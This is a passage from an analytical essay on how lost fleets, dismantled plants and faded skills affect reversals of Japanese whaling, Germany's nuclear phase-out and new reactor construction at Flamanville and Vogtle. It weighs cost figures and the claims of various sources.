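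But money and borrowed crews could make up for much of this. The research institute built a new station in Abashiri, and in 2017 whalers from other towns helped land and process 47 minke whales there. The whaling town of Ayukawa recovered from a much more sudden loss, the tsunami of March 2011, which destroyed its whaling station and ships. Promised public money turned out to be meant for the Antarctic fleet, so the local company rebuilt the station at its own expense and resumed whaling in 2012. It had kept its experienced workers, and it had good reason to rebuild quickly because the research hunt supplied about 40 per cent of its income.

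A few experienced people were evidently enough to restart small coastal whaling, but not to expand it. Ayukawa's station can handle whales only up to eight metres long. Gaibo Hogei's head was not hiring when Holm spoke to him, because he expected the government to keep catch limits low.

### Replacing the Nisshin Maru

Japan resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, within its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone. The offshore hunt depended on a single factory ship, the Nisshin Maru, which was close to the end of its life and cost $6–7 million a year to maintain. Replacing it was the biggest cost of staying in the business. In 2021 the ship's operator, Kyodo Senpaku, planned to spend $55 million on a new one, more than twice the entire Japanese industry's annual sales (*Japan's Last Whaling Mother Ship May Cost Too Much to Replace*, The Maritime Executive, 2021). Anti-whaling activists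 welcomed the order because they expected the debt to put the company out of business.

The industry had no profits to pay for the ship. DW's *Is Japan's whaling industry going under?* (2022) puts the government subsidy at about 5.1 billion yen, citing Fisheries Agency figures from 2019. The Maritime Executive reported about two dollars of subsidy for every dollar of sales, which would imply sales of roughly 2.5 billion yen. DW's figures for 2020 give a similar total, as 2,000 tons of meat at an average of 1,100 yen a kilogram would have brought in 2.2 billion yen. That average price was below the 1,200 yen a kilogram the whalers needed to break even.

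Sources disagree about how much government support remained by the time Kyodo Senpaku ordered the ship. DW reports that the government cut the subsidy to 1.3 billion yen for the first two years after Japan left the IWC, then replaced it with a loan of 340 million yen. The Maritime Executive reports loans of $9 million a year, nearly three times the loan DW describes. If DW is right about the cut, the two-to-one ratio describes the last period of research whaling better than 2020.

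The company went ahead with the ship, the Kangei Maru, anyway. In 2022 it expected the ship to cost 6 billion yen, but the final cost was 7.6 billion yen, or about $50 million, according to Ryall in *Japan starts sea trials of whaling mother ship Kangei Maru*. That is around three years of the industry's sales. The price in dollars had fallen slightly since 2021, but only because the yen had weakened.

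The Nisshin Maru retired in November 2023 (Ryall; The Maritime Executive, *Japan's New Whaling Ship Raises Concerns for Conservationists*, 2024). The Kangei Maru was ready in March 2024 and was due to start its first whaling voyage that May, so Japan had no factory ship in service for about six months.

The Nisshin Maru was a converted cargo vessel, so Japan had not built a whaling factory ship for 73 years. Almost nobody who had worked on the last one can still have been in the trade. Yet the builders finished the new ship less than three years after its order was reported in 2021, and they met the completion date that the whaling company had announced in 2022. Japanese shipyards had had plenty of other work, and most of what they needed to know applies to any ship. The whaling company could presumably supply the rest, because its crews had been processing whales at sea since the research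 hunt began in 1987.

Japan probably spent more on preserving its whaling fleet than on replacing the fleet's largest ship. At 5.1 billion yen a year, the subsidy would have paid for the factory ship Kangei Maru in about eighteen months. The comparison is rough, since the subsidy also paid for research and kept crews employed, and one year's figure may not be typical of the three decades. Preserving capacity had been cheap for the Admiralty, whose armour subsidies were small next to the price of the ships that needed the armour, but Japan's subsidy was large next to the price of a factory ship.

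A company interested only in profit would have had good reason to stop whaling when the old ship wore out. Kyodo Senpaku hoped for larger quotas and more customers. Its spokesman, Konomu Kubo, also argued that Japan should keep a small high-seas fleet in case of a food shortage, because whale meat had helped feed the country after the Second World War. The cost of reversal looked prohibitive compared with whale-meat sales, but it was small for a government or company with other reasons to continue.

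### Whether lost fleets kept anyone out

Japan is the best candidate for the demand test, because it wanted to resume commercial whaling throughout the moratorium and took more than thirty years to do it. It considered leaving the IWC in the early 1990s, when its fleet was in better condition than when it left in 2019, but hesitated for fear of damaging its international reputation, so lost capacity doesn't explain the wait. A whaler told Holm that leaving had always been an option, and that Japan took it after the United States and some European countries began abandoning international bodies that didn't suit them. Japan gave up Antarctic whaling at the same time, although the Nisshin Maru could still have made the voyage. A scientist who worked with the research institute described this as a concession to limit the damage to Japan's reputation, and Holm adds that it also ended an expensive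 subsidy.

Catches below the quota have several causes, so they are not clear evidence of lost capacity. Norway's whalers took 418 minke whales in 2026 out of a quota of 1,641, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) reports, and they usually fall far short. The quota had risen by 235 that year largely because the authorities carried over unused allowances, according to IceNews' *Norway faces concerns as whaling quota increases for 2026* (2026). Only a few Norwegian fishermen still hunt whales, but others could join them at moderate cost if whale meat sold well. In Japan, coastal whalers caught 88 minke whales in 2025 against a quota of 144, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*. Scarcity may be part of the reason, because the whalers of Ayukawa had struggled since 2013 to find enough minke whales nearby.

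Falling demand explains more. People in Japan ate over 200,000 tons of whale meat in 1962 and about 1,000 tons in 2021, as imported pork, chicken and beef took its place. The moratorium alone cannot have caused most of that decline, since Holm lists poor demand among the reasons large coastal whaling was already failing by 1987. The ban must have reduced the supply too, but customers did not return when commercial whaling resumed. Kyodo Senpaku has opened shops in Tokyo to attract them. In August 2026 it sent the Kangei Maru to the port of Hakata to encourage people there to eat whale, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026). Weak demand in Japan also hurts Iceland, which has exported most of its whale meat there, as Briefly's *Iceland Kills First Whales in Three Years As Controversial Hunting Season Resumes* (2026) reports.

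Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa left Antarctic whaling before the ban, and there is little sign that any of them later wanted to return. The Soviet Union objected to the ban and so was free to continue, yet Russia has not hunted commercially in recent years. The loss of the Soviet fleet may be part of the reason, but that would be clear only if Russia had tried to rebuild one. Cost would not have prevented any of these countries from resuming whaling. Norway's fishermen hunt minke whales without a factory ship, and Japan bought a new factory ship for about $50 million.

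The loss of whaling fleets may have helped the moratorium less directly, through votes at the IWC. Holm describes the membership that adopted it in 1982 as mainly former whaling nations and new members that had never hunted whales. A government with no whalers left had no whaling jobs to protect and little to lose from a ban. The industry's decline had removed much of the opposition, as Ritchie's account of the coalitions behind large technical systems would predict. However, overhunting had caused most of that decline before any ban existed. Environmental groups were also campaigning hard against whaling by the time of the vote, so some of these governments would probably have supported the moratorium even if they still had a few whaling companies.

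## Germany's closed reactors and the cost of restarting them

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a clearer test of lost capacity than the whaling moratorium, because the party that leads the government wanted to look into reopening some reactors while crews were dismantling them. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, called the exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, and in March he said it was irreversible.

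### The first phase-out and the second

The Greens pushed for an exit from nuclear power after they entered government with the Social Democrats (SPD), according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany* reports that in June 2001 the government and the four main energy companies agreed to limit reactors to an average life of 32 years. Fraunhofer IMW (2024), a research institute, dates the law enacting the exit to April 2002. At the end of 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. This required only another law because nearly all the reactors were still running.

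The extension lasted only a few months. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel's government withdrew the licences of eight reactors and ordered the other nine to close by the end of 2022.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's economy and environment ministries considered whether six nuclear reactors could help replace Russian gas, in a note titled *Prüfung des Weiterbetriebs von Atomkraftwerken aufgrund des Ukraine-Kriegs* (BMWK/BMUV, 2022). Three of the reactors were still running, and three (Brokdorf, Grohnde and Gundremmingen C) had closed just over nine weeks before the note, on 31 December 2021. Parliament eventually let the running reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, continue until 15 April 2023.

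The other three reactors stayed shut during the energy crisis. They had lost their right to operate and would have needed fuel and safety checks, but crews did not start dismantling Grohnde until January 2024 or Brokdorf until the end of that year. Missing equipment therefore explains very little of why Germany did not restart them.

### From lapsed licence to demolition

A closed reactor first loses its legal right to generate power. At Brokdorf that right lapsed at the end of 2021, and the Atomic Energy Act then required the owner to dismantle the plant without delay, according to PreussenElektra's *UVP-Bericht Stilllegung und Abbau KBR*. PreussenElektra, a subsidiary of the energy company E.ON, is dismantling eight German reactors. Parliament could restore the right to operate with a single amendment, but the plants would also need new federal and state permits, which would take longer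 to get.

The operating staff leave or change jobs over several years. World Nuclear News' *Defuelling of German plant completed* reports that PreussenElektra planned to shrink the shift crew at Brokdorf once the used fuel had left the building, and to move people to dismantling work. Those who move still know the plant but no longer practise running it. The average employee at the Isar site is 50, and PreussenElektra's chief executive, Guido Knott, expects to have too few specialists within some years even for dismantling. Germany could get help from abroad, because reactors of German or similar design are running or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina.

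Fuel is easier to replace. Workers at Grohnde had moved all 694 used fuel assemblies into storage casks by April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Grohnde nuclear fuel transfer completed*. A restarted plant would have to order a full load of new fuel, but fuel factories stay in business by supplying reactors elsewhere. The owner of Palisades, a closed American reactor, bought new fuel from the plant's old supplier about four years after the closure.

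Before dismantling a reactor, operators usually clean the primary circuit, the pipes and vessels that carry hot water from the core to the steam generators. Chemicals dissolve the radioactive oxide layer on the metal so that people can work nearby. Brussels Signal's *German nuclear group wants power plants back online by 2030* claims that acid flushing made Grohnde and Brokdorf "permanently unusable" and blames the Greens. The article gives no source for this, and neither PreussenElektra nor the regulators appear to have confirmed it.

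The claim is probably wrong, at least about the cleaning itself. At Grafenrheinfeld, another PreussenElektra reactor, engineers cleaned the whole primary circuit in 2010, and the plant then ran until June 2015. Staff of the plant and of AREVA, which did the cleaning, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that reactors worldwide had used the process without damage to their materials. AREVA had a commercial interest in saying this, but the plant's five years of operation after the cleaning support it. Palisades has also had its primary circuit cleaned as part of the work to reopen it.

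Cleaning a plant for dismantling is somewhat different from cleaning one that will run again. When AREVA cleaned Grafenrheinfeld again in 2016, after its closure, it ran four chemical cycles instead of three to clean it as thoroughly as possible. In 2010 the operators had also grown a new protective oxide layer on the bare metal as the plant started up, a step with no purpose at a reactor that will never run again. Without that layer, pipes neglected for years after cleaning might corrode. Engineers would have to inspect the pipes at Grohnde and Brokdorf to find out whether they have.

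Removing large components does much more damage. Pumps and steam lines are expensive, but manufacturers still make them, and utilities in many countries have replaced steam generators at working plants. The reactor pressure vessel, which holds the core, is much harder to replace. It is surrounded by a thick concrete wall called the biological shield. Once both are removed, restarting the plant would be close to building a new one.

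Dismantling the inside of a nuclear plant can be a bigger obstacle to restarting it than demolishing its cooling tower, which is a large concrete shell that a construction company could build again. At Isar, the tower will be the last visible structure removed, years after the reactor.

### The plants in late 2026

Isar 2, near Munich, is the reactor that Bavarian politicians most often want back, but its dismantling is well advanced. In a paper against restarting the reactors, the federal environment ministry, BMUV, says crews have removed all four main coolant pumps and the steam lines to the turbine. By October 2026 they were cutting up the parts inside the pressure vessel and preparing to remove the steam generators, according to Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*. That month Bavaria gave the operator, PreussenElektra, the last permit it needed, which covers the vessel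 and its shield. The company expects to finish dismantling the reactor in 2040.

Grohnde received its own final permit in May 2026, according to Energy Market Price's *Permit granted for the second phase of Grohnde decommissioning work* (2026). Workers have already removed parts of the primary cooling system and plan to make the first cut inside the vessel in early 2027. Brokdorf has no fuel left either. ANS's *Germany’s Unterweser completes removal of steam generators* reports that in 2021 PreussenElektra hired a subsidiary of the French utility EDF to dispose of the steam generators from both plants and two older reactors. The generators from Unterweser, one of the older reactors, were bound for a smelter in Sweden.

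RWE blew up both 160-metre cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025. In April 2026, Serrao found workers dismantling Emsland, another RWE plant (*Can Germany restart its nuclear program?*, 2026). EnBW, which owns Neckarwestheim 2, calls the dismantling of its five reactors essentially irreversible, according to a German newspaper report cited in Világgazdaság's *Óriási csalódás* (2026).

### Who says a restart is possible

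The best-known restart estimate comes from KernD, an association of nuclear manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes. Its 2025 position paper, *Electricity base load security, competitive electricity prices and independence*, proposed bringing back up to six reactors within three to five years. They would generate about 65 terawatt-hours a year, roughly an eighth of Germany's electricity demand in 2024. KernD put the investment at €1–3 billion per reactor, depending on how far dismantling had gone, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*. Germany closed six reactors in 2021 and 2023, so the proposal presumably includes Grohnde and Brokdorf, the two that acid had supposedly ruined.

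Members of the industry association KernD would gain from a restart. They include the nuclear suppliers Framatome and Westinghouse, but E.ON, RWE and EnBW have all left. Framatome would have work with or without a restart, since it also does dismantling work, such as helping to remove the steam generators at Unterweser.

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that Germany's recently closed reactors could run again. The signatories, listed in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, include former heads of Emsland and Philippsburg. Their experience running such plants makes their opinion worth more than a lobbyist's, but for the technical case they relied on a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear campaign group. The report concluded that Germany could modernise up to 14 reactors.

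The figure of 14 restartable reactors is hard to believe. Only nine German reactors stayed open after the 2011 closures, so at least five of the 14 must have closed by then. At Isar 1, which closed in 2011, crews have almost finished dismantling the biological shield. A Bundestag paper cites a more modest estimate from Radiant, that 12 gigawatts could be restarted for about €19 billion.

Jens Spahn, who leads the conservative group in parliament, used a lower figure when he reopened the debate in April 2026. The table lists these estimates alongside the only one from a company that owns the plants.

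| Who | What would restart | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernD | Up to 6 reactors | €1–3 billion each | 3–5 years |
| Radiant | 12 gigawatts | About €19 billion in all | A few years |
| Jens Spahn | The recently closed reactors | €9–10 billion in all | Not given |
| Markus Krebber, head of RWE | RWE's closed reactors | Not given | 3–4 years |

Krebber gave his estimate in November 2024, according to S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024). He called a restart unlikely but "not impossible", and said RWE would need permits, help training staff and a long-term contract for the electricity. E.ON's finance chief, Nadia Jakobi, said a restart would make no economic sense even if it were technically possible.

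By 2026 the operators had taken a firmer position. In *'Hüah! auf einem toten Pferd'?* (Ratzsch 2026), PreussenElektra said that it had removed large components, shut down many systems and considered its plants beyond reactivation. RWE cited only its legal duty to dismantle. BMUV is right that the former plants do not work and that nobody could simply switch them back on, but KernD has never proposed a restart that simple.

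The operators' opinions deserve weight because they know what is missing, but their reluctance doesn't prove the work is impossible. They have planned and contracted for dismantling, and a restart would expose them to years of political risk. The former managers argue that only nuclear law keeps other investors away. Ottmar Edenhofer, chief economist of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, sees nobody who would restart the old plants. No investor can make a binding offer while the ban stands, so it is hard to know who is right.

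### What Palisades has needed

The best available check on these estimates is Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor in Michigan that opened in 1971 and closed in May 2022. Its owner, Entergy, transferred it to Holtec to be dismantled. Workers removed the fuel within weeks, and the plant lost its permission to operate. But Holtec soon decided to reopen it, so it lost very little of its equipment.

The Palisades nuclear plant needed extensive repairs before it could restart. According to Free Times' *Palisades Nuclear Plant Begins Fuel Loading as Holtec Pursues Historic Restart* (2026), Holtec reinforced tubes in both steam generators, replaced nozzles on the control-rod drives and inspected the reactor vessel. Michigan contributed $300 million. The federal government offered up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees, as WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026)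 reports.

Holtec had hoped to have Palisades ready at the end of 2025. It began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted inside the reactor. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that on 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor was in cold shutdown, but it still needed tests before it could produce power. A month earlier, the US energy secretary had predicted that the plant would start around that time. WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) reports that Holtec's contract with its customers requires the plant to generate electricity by March 2027.

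The experience at Palisades suggests that KernD's schedule is optimistic. Palisades has not resumed generating power four and a half years after closing, even though the plant was nearly complete and has had support from two presidents and the state government. Isar 2 has lost its coolant pumps and some of the parts inside its reactor vessel, and Germany would have to change its law before repairs could begin. Five years would be a good result, and KernD published its estimate when the German plants were more complete than they are now.

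The costs are harder to compare. Public support for Palisades totals about $1.8 billion, which falls within KernD's range for a single reactor. That is $2.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with €1.6 billion per gigawatt for Radiant's 12 gigawatts of more heavily dismantled plant. The difference is partly due to Palisades' smaller size, since many repairs cost about as much at a small reactor as at a large one. The loans and grants are only a rough guide to the final cost, which may be higher.

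A second American restart, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, would supply Microsoft with electricity. Krebber considered it an easier job than restarting RWE's reactors because the owner had fully mothballed the plant, closing it but keeping it intact. The American cases therefore show that a reactor can recover fairly well from closure if nobody has dismantled it. No country has yet tested KernD's claim that a reactor can be restarted after as much dismantling as the German plants have undergone.

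### What Merz meant by irreversible

Merz can consistently regret the reactor closures and consider them irreversible. In January he told a business audience in Dessau that Germany should at least have kept its last reactors on the grid three years earlier, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. In March, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the turn away from nuclear power a strategic mistake. Merz agreed with her but said that this had no consequence for Germany, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*.

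His reason was that earlier governments had decided on the exit, and he called that decision irreversible. As a legal claim, this is false. Nicole Koch, KernD's managing director, replied that a democracy can change its laws, and Germany had already reversed one nuclear phase-out in 2010. His statement makes more sense as a claim about the state of the plants, or about his own government.

The events of 2025 suggest that he meant his government. Before that year's election, the conservatives promised to examine whether the last reactors could resume operation with acceptable technical effort and expense. After winning the election, Merz called for a moratorium on dismantling. The SPD, whose votes he needed for a majority, opposed a return to nuclear power, and the coalition agreement did not include the promised review. Merz said his party had to accept this.

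The conservatives therefore gave up the review before it could establish what a restart would cost. A government put off by lost capacity would more likely have held the review and dropped the restart once it had seen the cost. The SPD's objections also had little to do with missing equipment. Its environment minister, Carsten Schneider, called nuclear power expensive, dangerous and dependent on subsidies, and said the waste problem was unsolved. The SPD had led the government that closed the last three reactors while they still worked, so it would probably not have wanted them back even if they had stayed intact.

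Merz could have found another majority only with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which he refuses to work with. In March 2026 the AfD asked parliament to halt the dismantling and to restart Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2, Isar 2 and Brokdorf. An earlier Bundestag motion had also listed Grohnde. The omission may be a small sign that even supporters of a restart see their options shrinking.

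Politics alone can explain what Germany has done so far, but lost capacity has made the politics harder. In 2010 and 2022, a single vote could keep reactors running, with immediate benefits. A restart now takes at least three or four years, about as long as a parliamentary term. Krebber pointed out that RWE would be reopening its plants under the next government and would need protection in case that government changed course again. Supporters would have to win one vote and then keep a majority through at least one election, while paying for reactors that produced no electricity. The risk of another reversal could be as serious for a private investor as the missing pumps.

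Even if the SPD dropped its opposition, the conservatives might still decide that a restart cost too much. Their promise applied only if the cost was acceptable, and the operators say it is not. But Spahn's €9–10 billion is much less than the €30–50 billion he says other countries spend on a new nuclear plant, so the conservatives would at least have had a reason to order the review. The debate has not ended. In November 2026 the expert council of R21, a German think tank, called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026).

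### Whether dismantling was meant to prevent a return

Some supporters of nuclear power think their opponents are destroying the plants so that no later government can reopen them. Cicero's *Umweltministerium will Rückkehr zur Kernenergie verhindern*, an opinion article, accuses the environment ministry of blocking a return for ideological reasons and describes the demolition of cooling towers as an attempt to erase the industry's history. Ansage's *Abrissgenehmigung für Isar 2* (2026), on a partisan blog, claims that Bavaria's government wants to leave a future AfD government no plant to reopen.

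The timing of the dismantling plans is evidence against this. PreussenElektra applied to dismantle Grohnde and Brokdorf in 2017, more than four years before they closed, and arranged the disposal of their steam generators in 2021. The Greens were not in the federal government in 2017, and the energy crisis that made many Germans reconsider the phase-out was years away. Owners also have ordinary reasons to start dismantling quickly, because an idle nuclear site costs money to guard and the people who know it best are approaching retirement.

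The politics of the Isar 2 permits also makes a plot seem less likely. Bavaria's environment minister, Thorsten Glauber, had repeatedly called the exit a mistake, and when his ministry issued the first permit in 2024, he described it as another step down the wrong path in federal energy policy. The ministry issued it because federal law required dismantling. Ansage objects that the law allows delays for good reason and that Glauber could have used this provision. Doing so might have gained him some months, but PreussenElektra could have taken him to court.

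Some opponents of nuclear power are probably glad that dismantling makes a return harder, and a few may have supported it partly for that reason. The public record of applications and permits shows that operators carried out a legal duty on schedule. It doesn't show that the purpose was to prevent a restart, although the effect on the plants is much the same.

After the 2025 election, however, the government knew what that effect was. Merz had asked for a pause, and KernD had warned that every delay would make a restart more expensive. A pause would have kept the option open at a fraction of the cost of a restart, though someone would have had to pay for idle sites and postponed contracts. Dismantling continued after Merz became chancellor, even though he regretted the closures. PreussenElektra plans to finish cutting up the inside of Grohnde's reactor vessel by mid-2028, before the next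 regular federal election in 2029.

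## Building reactors again after decades without orders

A country with no closed reactors worth restarting has to build new ones, which requires an industry with the skills to do it. The United States and France both lost much of that industry without a ban, because their utilities stopped ordering reactors for decades. Their experience can show how lost skill makes building reactors harder, but not whether it makes a ban last. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, and in September 2026 its parliament voted to return to it.

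### What a reactor builder needs

Much of a nuclear plant is ordinary construction on a large scale. The reactor that the French utility EDF built at Flamanville, in Normandy, contains 400,000 tonnes of concrete and 4,000 kilometres of cable. The difficult parts are the ones that must not fail, and the builder has to prove they won't. EDF commissioned an audit of the project from Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), gives many examples.

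Welding was one of the problems at the Flamanville reactor. The safety case assumed that certain steam pipes would never break, which required welds of exceptional quality. In 2017 EDF announced that welds made between 2013 and 2016 fell short. It could repair about fifty of them, but another eight were in pipes passing through the containment building (the airtight structure around the reactor) and were much harder to reach. EDF first proposed to leave those eight as they were, then to repair them after start-up. The regulator rejected both proposals.

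Heavy forgings have also caused problems. The steel dome for the lid of the reactor vessel weighed more than 100 tonnes and measured over five metres across. Nobody can fully test such a piece without destroying it, so the manufacturer has to rely on production records and on tests of similar pieces. Poor records can therefore be almost as damaging as defects in the steel. When engineers found too much carbon in parts of the dome, the manufacturer had to carry out about 1,700 tests and measurements on three spare domes. In 2015 inspectors found many lapses in manufacturing and quality control at the Le Creusot forge, and proving that the parts were acceptable took expensive studies.

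Suppliers have to qualify their products under national rules, even if they have experience elsewhere. A German company based its pressure-relief valves for Flamanville on those in German reactors. It was due to deliver them in 2010, but the valves were still not fully qualified under French rules in October 2019.

The project also needs managers to coordinate this work, and inspectors and regulators to judge it. At the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia, several companies ran their own quality-assurance programmes at once. The operator had to write documents setting out each company's responsibilities, according to Southern Nuclear's *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024).

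### Vogtle and Flamanville

Vogtle 3 and 4 are the only reactors that American companies have both started and finished in over 30 years. The first cost estimate was $14 billion. *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?*, a commentary in Power Magazine by the project's former lead construction monitor, says the project cost $36 billion and took 15 years, both more than double the original estimates.

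Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had agreed to build them at a fixed price. It went bankrupt in March 2017, and its role shrank to engineering and design, according to the monitors' final report to the Georgia Public Service Commission. Two more Westinghouse reactors were under construction at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

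EDF approved Flamanville 3 in May 2006, at an estimated cost of €3.3 billion in 2005 prices. Workers poured the first concrete in December 2007, and EDF expected construction to take 54 months. By October 2019 its cost estimate was €12.4 billion in 2015 prices. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024, seventeen years after the first concrete.

In the early 2000s EDF had more generating capacity than it needed, but it expected to replace its oldest reactors from about 2020. Folz reports that EDF wanted the reactor before then as a demonstration plant, partly to maintain the industry's skills. The prospect of losing those skills was a reason to build, the opposite of what the ratchet would predict, although EDF was also worried about a rival bid in Finland.

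### What the inquiries said about lost skills

Folz devotes a chapter to what he calls a general loss of skills. Work on France's previous reactors had begun between 1984 and 1991, 16 to 24 years before Flamanville. Specialists had retired, and those who stayed had not been using their skills. EDF had lost some of its ability to run a large project, and its design offices sometimes issued specifications that nobody could meet. Factories that made nuclear components had moved to other work or had too little to do.

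The worst case was the factory at Chalon Saint-Marcel, which belonged to the reactor manufacturer Areva NP, now Framatome. In 2010 Areva found defects in 80 per cent of the welds attaching fittings to the vessel lid. More defects emerged during repairs, which lasted until 2015. Folz blames a deep decline in the factory's skills on its long period of low activity. France was also short of qualified welders, and inspectors passed some welds that were full of defects. An Assemblée nationale inquiry into the steam-pipe welds, published in 2019, also attributed the defects partly to a loss of industrial skills. The finance minister then gave EDF a month to produce a plan to address problems such as skills shortages, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*.

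Throughout these years, French engineers maintained a large fleet of working reactors and carried out major inspections every ten years. This work preserved the skill of running reactors much better than the skill of building them. Similarly, work on cruiser guns in Britain did not keep factories ready to make battleship guns.

American officials gave similar explanations for Vogtle. An energy department report, summarised by Fortune (2023), lists a shortage of experienced workers, defective work that had to be redone, incomplete designs, unrealistic schedules, workers leaving for other jobs, and absences during the pandemic. Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* adds that between 40 and 80 per cent of components failed their tests during some periods, and that prefabricated modules arrived late, incomplete or both. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution,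 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, said the workforce problems were no surprise in a country that had not built a new nuclear plant in decades.

These accounts show that skills were missing, but not how much of the extra spending and delay this caused. EDF, Areva and the energy department might all find it easier to blame a generation without orders than bad decisions. Folz, at least, criticises EDF's decisions just as harshly.

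### How long a practised industry takes

Some of the overrun at Flamanville came from a schedule that was too short by the standard of EDF's own record. EDF planned for 54 months, but Paluel 1, the first of an earlier French series, had entered service 100 months after its first concrete, at a time when orders were plentiful. The table uses Folz's figures for the time from the start of construction to fuel loading.

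| Reactor | Work began | Months to fuel loading |
|---|---|---|
| Chooz B1, France | 1984 | 142 |
| Civaux 2, France | 1991 | 98 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 171 (forecast in 2019) |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 180 (forecast in 2019) |
| Taishan 1, China | 2009 | 102 |
| Taishan 2, China | 2010 | 108 |

Chooz B1, the first reactor of its series, took almost twelve years to reach fuel loading, even though France had been building reactors steadily until then. EDF had surplus generating capacity and may not have been in a hurry, so Paluel is the fairer comparison.

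The two reactors at Taishan are the best test of how much lost skill matters, because they share Flamanville's basic design, the EPR, and China had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years. Folz says this maintained and enlarged China's supply of skilled people, especially welders. Even so, the reactors took 110 and 113 months to enter commercial service instead of the planned 52, and cost about 60 per cent more than budgeted. At 2019 exchange rates the pair cost €12.35 billion, about as much as EDF then expected to spend on one EPR.

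A practised industry therefore seems to need about nine years to build a reactor like this, and Flamanville took seventeen. Lost skill can explain at most the eight-year difference, and probably less, because Taishan had other advantages. It had a spacious site, a second reactor to borrow parts from, and a project team that stayed on site throughout. It also started later and could learn from early mistakes in Finland and France. Lower Chinese wages presumably account for some of the difference in cost.

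South Korea also kept building. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) notes that South Korea, China and Japan have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. This fits the idea that steady orders preserve skill. But a single state-controlled utility orders South Korea's reactors, which makes it easier to repeat a design and keep a team together. There are also few independently verified costs from any of the three countries, so South Korea is better evidence about construction speed than about cost.

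### Dividing up the extra cost

EDF tried to break down the cost overrun at Flamanville by cause, using its 2015 estimate. The cost of contracts with suppliers and builders had risen from €2.8 billion to about €8.35 billion, and the cost of engineering from €500 million to about €2.15 billion.

| Cause | Share of growth in contracts | Share of growth in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| More material and extra work | 35% | 27% |
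| New regulatory demands | 12% | 20% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems | 38% | 9% |

EDF has no separate category for lost skill, which would show up mostly as mishaps and delay. Those two categories make up 53 per cent of the growth in both columns, or roughly €3.8 billion, and most of the later increases also fell into them. The 53 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the effect of lost skill than an estimate of it, because a new and complicated design would have caused some mishaps and delay even for an experienced builder. But a better-practised EDF might not have underestimated the amount of material so badly. Folz calls the breakdown imprecise and sometimes arbitrary.

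Unfinished design probably did as much harm as missing skill. When EDF committed itself to Flamanville, detailed engineering had barely begun. Managers forecast 5 million hours of engineering and expected to have 40 per cent of it done by the first concrete, but the total later passed 20 million hours. Engineers made some 4,500 design changes, and builders had to redo finished work. Vogtle also started with incomplete designs. American companies had made the same mistake in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were building dozens of reactors, so more experience might not have prevented it.

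Changing rules account for a smaller share, though their effect is sometimes hard to separate from that of lost skill. At Flamanville, either problem alone would have delayed the vessel lid. In 2006 Areva chose to apply new French rules for pressure equipment before it had to, and it then spent about five years agreeing with the regulator on how to qualify the lid. During that time its factory was making the faulty welds.

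Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, attribute the cost differently. They compare two cost models from the US energy department, one for a well-run reactor entering service in 1987 and one for a typical reactor of the same size and date. The typical one cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 98 months instead of 72. In their model, rework causes 48 per cent of the extra cost, low productivity on site 30 per cent, interest 18 per cent and late supplies 4 per cent, though late supplies cause 36 per cent of the delay. They trace 41 per cent of the extra cost to designers and managers, 26 per cent to construction firms, 22 per cent to the regulator and 11 per cent to equipment suppliers.

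These shares depend heavily on assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues chose their own values for the competence of designers and builders, and based site productivity on Vogtle, where workers needed 1.3 to 1.4 hours for each hour of planned work. But the two cost models reflect American experience in 1987, when companies had been building reactors for decades. A typical plant still cost much more than a good one, so rework and poor productivity can occur without a gap in construction.

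Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American reactor costs rose as the industry gained experience. In their data on 107 plants, the cost of a reactor more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four standard designs they examined separately, the first plant was the cheapest, despite the problems of building a design for the first time. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

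The study also follows the direct costs of containment buildings up to 2017. About 80 per cent of the increase came after 1987. A new design that needed a steel shell five times as thick accounted for 70 per cent of that later increase, which has nothing to do with lost skill. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 per cent of the increase over the whole period to safety inspections and similar interruptions on site, somewhat more than the regulatory shares at Flamanville and in the 1987 model.

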